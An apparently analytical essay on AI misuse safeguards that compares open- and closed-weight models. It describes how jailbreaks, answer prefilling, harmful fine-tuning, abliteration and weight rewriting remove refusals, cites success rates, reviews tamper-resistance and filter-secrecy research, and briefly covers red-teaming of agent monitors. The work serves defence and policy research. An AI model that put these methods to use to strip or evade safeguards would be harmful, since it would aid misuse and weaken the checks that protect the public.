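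Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without any classifiers, to imitate how a motivated attacker would use each kind. This is reasonable, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off, but part of any difference in score between the two kinds comes from comparing a whole service with a model on its own. The index is therefore a good guide to what an attacker would face, but a poor one to which developer is better at training a model to refuse.

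### Two open-weight models

FAR.AI has also tested two leading Chinese models whose developers follow an open-weight approach, and at first sight both results look like evidence against publishing weights. The first was DeepSeek V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Each of three attacks then succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of requests in every field they tested:

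| Attack | Overall success | Attacker's time | Control the attacker needed | What the host could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public for the previous model | 100 percent | About 15 minutes | The user's message | Block the known text, or screen the answers |
| A new jailbreak written as a prompt | 99.6 percent | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the standing instructions | Screen the answers |
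| Supplying the start of the model's answer | 99.6 percent | About 150 minutes | Both of these, and the opening of the answer | Not let users write the opening |

The last column is an inference from the kind of access each attack used. All three attacks went through DeepSeek's official service, without needing a copy of the weights. Like Anthropic or OpenAI, DeepSeek received each request on its own machines and could have checked both requests and responses. The test therefore shows how poorly DeepSeek protected its service, and a closed model with equally weak protection would have failed in the same way.

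The first attack is the most telling because it worked unchanged. When Timm and colleagues built their leaderboard, they rewrote public jailbreaks because they assumed that companies quickly block the exact versions in circulation. DeepSeek had apparently not blocked this one. The attacks succeeded on the one copy of the model that DeepSeek could have protected, though Struppek and colleagues rightly stress that nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model already in use.

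Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence that the weights matter. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 percent when they began its answer for it with the same short text each time.

A company that hosts a model can refuse to let users write the start of the model's answer, and outsiders then have to find another method. Someone who runs a downloaded copy controls everything the model reads, including the start of its answer, so no company can block the attack there. The attack takes a few lines of text and requires no further training of the model and no technical skill beyond running it.

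The 99.4 percent again measures willingness, and a model that agrees to everything can still be of little use to a hacker if it lacks the skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive hacking skills and planned to publish the weights. NIST reported that the safeguards on the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, allowed help with developing exploits.

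FAR.AI's own work on the leaderboard shows how easily people switch to a less restricted model. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro to write test questions. They then had three open-weight models rate the more technical questions, because closed models often refused.

### Weight status or developer effort

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on two closed models, Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, and only Fable 5 held out. Closed weights alone therefore don't explain Fable 5's resistance, although comparing it only with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro would suggest that they make a model safe.

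Other testers have found similar differences among closed models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers 15 models, and attack success rates across them ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent with single messages and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent when the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal. The rankings also changed, so a buyer who saw only the single-message results could choose badly. When the attacker could continue, success rose by more than 54 percentage points against Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1, but fell against all three of Amazon's Nova models.

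Cisco and F5 both sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about AI security, but that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the differences between other companies' models. F5 publishes an index of how well models resist common attacks. In August 2026, Fable 5 entered the index at the top and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* (2026).

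Changes within one company are better evidence, because more factors stay constant. A later edition of the index, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, so SpaceXAI went from last place to near the top while keeping its weights closed. FAR.AI found a smaller improvement. Its hand-built attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields. SpaceXAI seems to have improved only its biology safeguards between those two versions.

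Timm and colleagues credit the strong results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. For developers who want to catch up, Timm and colleagues recommend filters on requests and answers, programs that read the model's reasoning before it answers, and monitors that watch its internal computations. They also recommend training the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's.

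Only the last of these goes into the weights. The others work as long as the developer or a cooperating host runs the model. So weight status and effort both matter. Keeping the weights private gives a developer more places to add protection, but the developer still has to do the work, and the $58 price for Grok 4.5 shows how little its private weights protected it without that work. A developer that publishes its weights can work just as hard, but it has to put nearly all of the protection into the model itself.

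A cleaner experiment would test one open-weight model twice, first on its own and then behind the full set of classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI uses. The difference would show how much protection the classifiers add, and how much other companies with closed models are failing to use.

Averages for open and closed models are less informative, because developers choose which kind to release. Companies that worry most about misuse may be more likely to keep their weights private, and they would probably train their models more carefully either way. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst, but that finding concerns how models behave as autonomous agents, not whether users can misuse them.

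The spread also weakens the protection that the best safeguards provide. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who fails to break one model can try another. If Grok 4.5 is good enough for a task, an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses only has to break Grok. The argument that withholding weights only delays misuse usually concerns open-weight models that catch up, but here the alternative is another closed model that is already on sale. Fable 5's safeguards fully protect only the abilities that every less guarded model lacks, whether or not its weights are public.

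### Fine-tuning services

Customers of a fine-tuning service can change a closed model's behaviour without seeing its weights, so these services provide another test of whether withholding weights protects safeguards. In February 2025, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning had removed the safeguards from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. It reported the same result for a smaller open-weight version of DeepSeek's R1.

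They scored the models on a standard set of harmful requests, based on whether a model answered and how specific and convincing its answer was. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and none scored above 6 percent for harmfulness. Afterwards, all four rarely refused and scored above 80 percent, with the three closed models scoring about as high as the open one.

OpenAI and Anthropic screened the examples that customers uploaded, but the attack got past the screening. Google did not block harmful examples before training. Screening is difficult because the provider has to predict from the examples how the finished model will behave, and a set of mostly harmless examples can still change how the model responds to harmful requests.

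However, Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, which still ran on the companies' machines. No one could have imposed such a filter on the altered copy of R1. The closed models' developers could have stopped the attacks but didn't, much like DeepSeek with its own service a year later. Murphy and colleagues doubted that a simple filter would stop a more sophisticated attack, and they knew of no guaranteed defence against one.

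All of these models are long out of date, and fewer outsiders can now do what Murphy and colleagues did. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning, which will stop attackers from using it on closed models but will also take it away from businesses that used it for ordinary purposes. Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini. The 2025 results don't show how well Google now screens the training examples or the tuned model's answers, and a service that screens both could be much harder to abuse.

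Murphy and colleagues proposed that developers assess any model that customers can fine-tune as if it had no safeguards. This is too pessimistic about a service that screens every answer. It is about right for a service that screens only the training examples, because once a harmful set gets through, the model will no longer refuse harmful requests and nothing else will block its answers.

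## What hiding the safeguards' design adds

A developer can keep control of a model without hiding how its classifiers work, so secrecy about their design needs a separate justification. The evidence that this secrecy slows attackers is weaker than the evidence for controlling access.

### What a developer can hide

Hiding a classifier's existence is rarely worth the trouble for a developer, because customers want to hear about safeguards and attackers learn of the classifier once it starts blocking their requests. Anthropic, for example, described Fable 5's classifiers in its launch announcement.

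Developers more often keep the rules and thresholds secret. A typical classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold, say 0.5. If one classifier checks requests and another checks answers, the user sees an answer only when both scores are low enough. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless work. An attacker who could see the scores would know how close a failed attempt came to getting through, which they can't tell from a refusal alone.

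The examples used to train a classifier show what kinds of request it can recognise, and so suggest what it might miss. They may also be dangerous in themselves, because a classifier that recognises good instructions for making a weapon may have been trained on such instructions. A developer would therefore have reason to withhold the examples even if they revealed nothing about the classifier's weaknesses.

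Finally, a developer can hide which layer refused. If the model and every classifier return the same message, an attacker doesn't know which of them to try to bypass. But a biologist whose legitimate request is refused can't tell either, so they don't know whether to reword it or apply for wider access.

### How much ignorance slows attackers

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reported that attacks on a set of layered safeguards succeeded on 71 percent of very harmful requests when the attacker could query the target first, and on 33 percent with no prior interaction. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that an outsider could approximate the hidden filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from the systems' replies, achieving a rule-matching rate above 92 percent for less than $85 in usage fees.

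The drop from 71 to 33 percent shows the effect of restricting access to the safeguards, not of keeping their design secret. Neither attack used the weights of the safeguards it targeted. The less successful one lacked the chance to send them requests and learn from the replies, which developers restrict with rate limits and bans. If anything, the 33 percent is evidence against the value of secrecy, since a third of the attempts worked on safeguards that the attacker had never tried.

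McKenzie and colleagues built these safeguards themselves around a fairly small open-weight model, so the percentages don't carry over to a current commercial service. The conditions also favoured the defence, because the researchers let the classifiers refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, a rate they call impractical for most applications.

The 71 percent result does give one reason to hide which layer blocked a request. The attacker could tell, as McKenzie and colleagues say users of Claude Opus 4's service could in 2025. Returning the same message from every layer would remove that advantage, with little downside apart from confusing honest users.

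The $85 in the other study leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a company can look for suspicious queries and cut off whoever sends them. Their copies may imitate the model's own refusals as well as the filters, because a service's replies mix those refusals with the filter's blocks. This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to predict what the service will refuse.

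Neither study directly measures how much protection comes from keeping the design secret. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group of attackers a full description of the classifiers, give another group no description, and allow both the same number of requests.

### Testing against an informed attacker

Researchers usually test a defence as if the attacker knew how it worked, because testing only with existing attacks can make the defence look stronger than it is. When McKenzie and colleagues tried existing attacks, none of them designed for layered safeguards, their best set of safeguards stopped every very harmful request. An attack designed for layered safeguards then succeeded 71 percent of the time.

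They similarly criticize Anthropic's first evaluation of its classifiers, in which people tried to break them for a limited time. They think this may imitate attackers with low or medium skill well, but could severely overestimate how secure the system is.

A developer also can't know how much its attackers have found out. Employees leave and documents leak, and people may work out a filter's behaviour from its replies. The result of a test that follows Kerckhoffs's principle still holds after any of this happens.

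But a developer can test on this assumption without publishing anything. Suppose that 5 percent of harmful requests get through when the attacker knows nothing about the safeguards, and 60 percent when the attacker has read the full design. If one attacker in five has the design, about 16 percent of requests get through (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5). Publishing the design would raise that to 60 percent. The developer now knows that its safeguards are weak, and it has a good reason not to publish the design until it has improved them.

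Secrecy helps here, but the benefit is fragile. If one informed attacker posts a reusable jailbreak, the other four no longer need to understand the design. If the developer improves the safeguards until informed attackers succeed only 6 percent of the time, secrecy lowers attackers' success rate by at most one percentage point, so publishing the design would do little harm.

### OpenAI's open classifiers

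In late October 2025, OpenAI went further than describing a classifier and published two, including their weights, under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. Nolan (2025) explained in *OpenAI's new safety tools* that a company that trains its own classifier has to collect examples of forbidden content, and collect more whenever its rules change. OpenAI's classifiers instead take a written policy as part of their input, so a company can change the rules by editing a document.

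David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that publication would help attackers as well as defenders and make it easier to get around "the classifiers and other similar safeguards". Someone with the weights can automatically try hundreds of thousands of inputs without risking an account ban. Inputs found this way on open models sometimes also work on closed ones. Publishing one company's classifier could therefore weaken safeguards that other companies have kept private. This is a more serious objection than the risk to businesses that choose to use the published classifier.

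Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some problems in the short term but stronger defences in the long term. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined jailbreakers would probably succeed anyway, so developers might as well have a tool that stops less determined people. He and his colleagues had recently discovered, by chance, a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95 percent of the time.

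Trager's argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because a published classifier that resembles those of the best services helps an attacker more when those services are harder to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI's prepared attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though a determined specialist might still succeed.

Work by McKenzie and colleagues gives some support to the case for long-term benefits. They could compare several published classifiers because anyone can download them. Many did very poorly against simple existing attacks, and a general-purpose model given a few examples did better than the best purpose-built classifier. A company choosing a classifier can use that finding. Anthropic's safeguards are private, so the team had to build an imitation, and nobody can be sure how well results on the imitation apply to the original.

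With OpenAI's release, each company can write its own policy and keep it private, but a private policy gives less protection than the secret key of a published cipher. Nolan describes attacks that get a classifier to disregard its policy, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need to know what the policy says.

### What outside checkers miss

Secrecy also limits people who want to check a company's safeguards. Zingg and colleagues point out that users of a closed model can run only black-box checks, such as comparing its answers with earlier ones or rerunning published benchmarks. They have to trust that the service runs the advertised model and that later updates won't change how it behaves.

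These checks aren't enough for a serious audit, partly because they don't show which safeguard is working. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the refusals that came from a text filter and those that came from the two open-weight models it guarded, in three cases that a table of results would not have distinguished. The filter accounted for none of the refusals when the harmful content arrived in a form it couldn't read, 41 to 45 percent when it received a disguised attack as text, and 99 percent when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no filter in real use would see.

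In another of their tests, two filters looked about equally good, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100. The first filter had produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but the second had produced none, and all 91 came from the model behind it. Whoever runs the system can easily count how many refusals came from the filter, but an outsider can't tell whether the filter or the model refused.

The model's refusals can therefore hide a broken classifier. Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests on its own, and a working classifier catches nine-tenths of the rest. If the classifier stops working, an auditor who sends 20 harmful requests has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of getting 20 refusals. An auditor who can read the logs would immediately see that the classifier had blocked nothing.

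Filters sometimes fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a classifier gap that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the document. The Next Web's article on the gap is titled *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who tested only the public service would not have examined the contractors' traffic. But Anthropic had full access and missed the gap too, so access helps only if someone uses it to check.

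METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had three researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's report. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) found that examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

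That part of the report is about models that act against their developer's wishes, not people who misuse them, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse classifiers. Still, just reading the fuller document changed the reviewers' view, which is striking because their review was fairly light and they ran no tests on Anthropic's systems.

According to the blogger's review, Anthropic kept monitoring weaknesses out of the public report so that they wouldn't end up in search indexes or training data, where a future model could pick them up. This reason justifies keeping details off the web but not keeping them from reviewers, and it doesn't always require removing everything. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the report and published the review. Claude objected that the company had redacted one highly informative incident in full when it could have published an abstracted version.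 The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

### Private access for vetted testers

A company can show its safeguards to chosen outsiders without making them public. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that they had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's prompts and settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Like the informed attacker in the previous tests, they knew how the safeguards worked, but they were working on OpenAI's behalf. They found several new vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

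In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. According to its headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic had a veto over the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did not use it and redacted nothing.

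Even without a veto, a company can keep evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, rather than to protect safeguards. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

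Even with this access, METR didn't agree with Anthropic on everything. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If reviewers publish a verdict without evidence, the public still has to trust them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that companies can learn from one another's safety work and outside scientists can judge how well the reviewers did their job. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, is mainly concerned with losing control of AI, but the argument applies equally to misuse safeguards. The argument also allows some secrecy. For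 one investigation that Cotra describes as a fairly good example, METR published an appendix on the methods but left out the prompts and code.

Critics doubt that the reviewers are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. These concerns are good reasons to want several reviewers, and access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes the findings. They support black-box testing less strongly, because even a perfectly independent auditor limited to it couldn't find many of the flaws.

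### What to publish and what to keep replaceable

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer may rely on keeping something secret if it can replace the secret cheaply after a leak. Applied to safeguards, this suggests roughly the following division:

| Part of the safeguards | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers exist, and what subjects and traffic they cover | Publish | Attackers discover much of this by using the service, and outsiders need it to notice gaps |
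| Results of tests against informed attackers, including each layer's share of refusals | Publish | Customers can compare services, and totals don't contain a working attack |
| Details of a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed | Show to vetted testers, and publish after the repair | Early publication helps attackers more than anyone who can't make the repair |
| Examples used to train classifiers | Show to vetted testers | Some are dangerous, and collecting new ones takes time |
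| Exact thresholds and the questions in private tests | Keep private and change often | The developer can replace them cheaply |

Private test questions work well as a key because a developer can write new ones if they leak. The developer can keep the questions secret while publishing how it scores the test, which addresses Hall and colleagues' worry that a published measure becomes easier to game.

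A threshold is easier to replace than a whole filter but makes a worse key, because changing it may not stop an attack that already works. An attack that scores 0.1 passes a threshold of 0.5, and it still passes if the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2. Replacing the whole filter is more likely to stop the attack, but the price of copying the new filter may not deter attackers. Suppose that copying a filter costs $85 and the developer replaces it every week with one different enough to make the old copy useless. An attacker would pay about $4,400 a year to copy every new filter, and a hundred attackers who split the cost would pay $44 each. The developer would still have to catch and ban the accounts that do the copying.

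Choosing safeguards at random comes closer to using a real key. Suppose a developer has five classifiers but can run only one on each answer. It could publish this design and pick the classifier at random each time. An attack that gets past four of the five has an 80 percent chance of passing once, but only about a 1 percent chance of passing 20 times in a row (0.8^20). An attacker who knows the design still can't predict which classifier will run next, so a project that needs 20 harmful answers would need an attack that gets past all five.

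## What changes when the weights are public

A developer can swap classifiers, adjust thresholds and choose safeguards at random only on machines it controls. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer change the defence it released, and attackers can study that defence for as long as they like.

Publishing the weights gives the attacker the information advantage that the developer of a closed service has. The attacker can watch what happens inside the model as it refuses, try a thousand changes overnight and keep the one that works best. The developer never sees the failed attempts, so it can't learn from them. The user also decides whether to run any classifier released with the model.

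The developer also has to choose its safeguards before release, knowing only the attacks that exist by then, while an attacker can use any technique that anyone publishes later. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that somebody discovers an inexpensive way past a model's built-in safeguards. Even if no method known at release could break them, they would have only about a 34 percent chance of lasting three years (0.7^3).

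Developers still have some advantages over attackers. They may know unpublished details of how they trained the model, and they usually have more computing power and expertise. But these advantages are useful mainly before release, while developers can still change the model or withhold it.

### How people remove safeguards

The oldest method is retraining on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This is usually quick, because refusal training suppresses harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge. In research from 2023, the method cut the refusal rate of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights to about 1 percent, for less than $200 on a single graphics card. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, cites this research in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). Larger models cost more to retrain, as Anthropic found with GLM-5.3.

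People can also edit the model's weights directly, without further training. A model's internal activity differs consistently between requests it refuses and requests it answers, and an attacker can change the weights to suppress that difference. This is usually called "abliteration". It sometimes makes the model worse at other things. CTC Sentinel reports that it gets harder as models grow, but researchers have done it to Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

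An attacker can steer a model's output without changing its weights. FAR.AI's attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro did this by supplying the start of the model's answer. This method works because a model that has apparently begun to help will often continue.

An attacker can also combine these methods, or skip the work by downloading a copy that someone else has altered.

### Tamper resistance

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive all this. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal too expensive or tedious for most people. By that standard, progress has been modest. Developers often report that their new defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other teams' tests, the best defences last only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Even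 a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to remove.

Part of the discrepancy comes from inconsistent testing. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for testing tamper resistance, points out that studies use different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success differently. A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only against attacks with weak settings.

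A defence can also look strong because its developers expected the wrong attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two prominent defences designed to resist retraining. TAR simulates retraining attacks while it trains the model, and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM links harmful and harmless learning so that teaching the model to do harm damages its general abilities. Kuo and colleagues edited the models' internals or supplied the start of an answer, without retraining the models.

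For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the results of editing across three sets of harmful requests were:

| Safeguard | Harmful answers before the attack | Harmful answers after editing | General knowledge score before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5 to 13 percent | 85 to 97 percent | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 0 to 2 percent | 73 to 96 percent | 63.0 |
| TAR | 4 to 29 percent | 26 to 62 percent | 47.4 |

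Across the protected models, which had one to eight billion weights, Kuo and colleagues summarise the change as a rise from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, although TAR started at 29 percent on one set. TAR resisted best, but it also lowered the model's score by about 20 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25, a loss few developers would accept.

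These rates are generous to the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. A single variant chosen at random got harmful answers from the SEAM model only 4 or 5 percent of the time. But when they first tried the variants on a separate set of requests and kept the best five, the rate was between 69 and 95 percent. Making 96 attempts at every request would be conspicuous on a closed service, but nobody notices them on a private copy, so the generous count fairly describes what an attacker can do there.

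Kuo and colleagues also tried to counter editing by simulating the edit during training, as TAR does with retraining. In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, this reduced the success rate of editing from 99 to 65 percent but did nothing against retraining. Combined with TAR, it left the success rates at 67 percent for editing and 43 percent for retraining. The combination is an improvement, but hardly enough to justify releasing a dangerous model.

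*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found the same weakness in a different group of models. One had a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM, and another had learned safe behaviour from the start of training instead of at the end. Harmful answers rose substantially when the researchers steered the output or suppressed the internal signs of refusal.

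A newer approach tries to stop a model from learning forbidden material that it doesn't yet know. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and record which parts of the network respond. They then alter those parts of the real model so that further training hardly changes them. Their forbidden material was facts about invented authors, with one batch used for the defence and another for the attack.

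An attacked model with one billion weights, while still useful for other things, scored at most 28 percent on the forbidden facts with the defence and 50 percent without it. On a model with nine billion weights, the defence made almost no difference, with scores of 98.4 percent with it and 98.5 without. On one with eight billion, the result was worse with the defence, at 86 percent, than without it, at 54. Li and colleagues had better results with hazardous biology, where the defended model scored 34 percent after 125 training steps and the undefended one 65. But 125 steps is a very short attack, and an older method did almost as well.

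The differences between model sizes are worrying because academic teams mostly test defences on small models rather than the large ones developers want to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well safeguards for open-weight models work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

### Scrambling the weights

To keep people from reading and changing the weights, a developer might release them in a form that people can run but not read. Several such schemes exist, mostly to stop customers from copying a company's model. *TaylorMLP*, for example, replaces some weights with other numbers that produce the same answers, but up to eight times more slowly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered the original weights from it in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*. They complain that designers of such schemes rely on informal arguments, whereas cryptographers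 try to show that breaking a cipher would require solving a mathematical problem that no one has yet solved.

Other schemes keep a secret in a protected part of the user's device and let the ordinary processor work on scrambled weights. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that several leading schemes amount to combinations of four simple operations, such as reordering the columns of a table of weights or adding a limited amount of noise. They built one attack that works on all of these schemes.

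The researchers measured success by comparing three attackers, each with a little of the training data and the public model from which the company built its private one. With nothing else, an attacker could build a copy that answered 62.5 percent of test questions correctly on average. Adding the unscrambled weights raised this to 91.1 percent, or 1.46 times as much. Adding the scrambled weights raised it to about 90 percent, or 1.45 times as much, so the scrambling gave almost no protection.

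Zhou and colleagues propose two extra operations that bring the third attacker back down to 1.00 times the baseline. They tested these only against their original attack, without adapting it to the new scheme, and they don't claim that the scheme is secure in general. All their models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights. Their attack uses the public model as a guide to the private one, so it might do worse on a model that a company had trained from scratch in secret.

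Even perfect scrambling would prevent only retraining and editing. Users could still run the model unobserved and reword a request indefinitely. Casper and colleagues discuss a stricter arrangement in which users run an encrypted model and the developer has to encrypt each input for them. This would restore some of the developer's control, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

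### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can filter dangerous information out of the training data so that removing a model's safeguards gives an attacker little. The attacker then has to find the missing information and train the model on it, which should take much longer than extracting information the model has already learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, more than 8 percent of the total, although many were harmless. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some of them in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the filtered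 models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues found, using harmless stand-in questions, that the filtered models knew much less about the relevant biology. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what defences added after training can withstand. This looks like the most promising result for tamper resistance so far.

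O'Brien and colleagues reported two weaknesses in their filtering method. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search engine. Another defence helped with this, but none of their defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and would hinder a trained biologist with the right papers less.

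In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and they argue that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came largely from which set the models happened to have. Suppose, for example, that a model's behaviour depends only on the product of two weights. It behaves identically whether they are 1 and 1 or 4 and ¼. But training adjusts each weight in proportion to the other, so a single step changes the product in proportion to the sum of their squares. That sum is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the second version learns about eight times as fast.

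Rosati and colleagues rewrote the published models in a similar way, which takes a single pass over some of the weights and no extra data. They then retrained each model for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology:

| Model | Score on the questions used for retraining | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Filtered | 58.5 percent | 45.3 percent |
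| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 percent | 54.0 percent |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 percent | 42.7 percent |

Rewriting the filtered model eliminated its disadvantage on the questions used for retraining. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Their results on new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, don't quite support this. On those questions, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs of each attack, it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real. They also didn't repeat the much longer attack that O'Brien and colleagues had used.

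In the last row, a change that removed no knowledge from an unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as a filtered one. This makes a developer's claims harder to judge, because a developer could pass a tamper-resistance test this way and an attacker could rewrite the model again before starting.

How thoroughly the developer filters training data also matters. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, it reused an older filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology.

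A calculation suggests why halving does so little. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer drops each with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten disappear is about 0.1 percent (0.5^10). A filter that catches 90 percent of such documents removes the fact completely 35 percent of the time, and one that catches 99 percent does so 90 percent of the time. Models don't necessarily learn a fact from a single document, so the real effect of a filter may be larger. But a developer still has to remove nearly every document to be confident that the model won't learn the fact.

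Casper and colleagues judge from the studies so far that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and poorly for narrow topics and tendencies such as refusing. Hacking is particularly difficult, because a model that doesn't know how attackers break into software is also less useful for securing it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI couldn't rely on safeguards for gpt-oss, so it asked how dangerous the models would be without them. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The card also examines whether releasing the larger model would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

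Wallace and colleagues simulated an attack by a skilled group that had millions of dollars' worth of computing and could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. Then they trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, and separately trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

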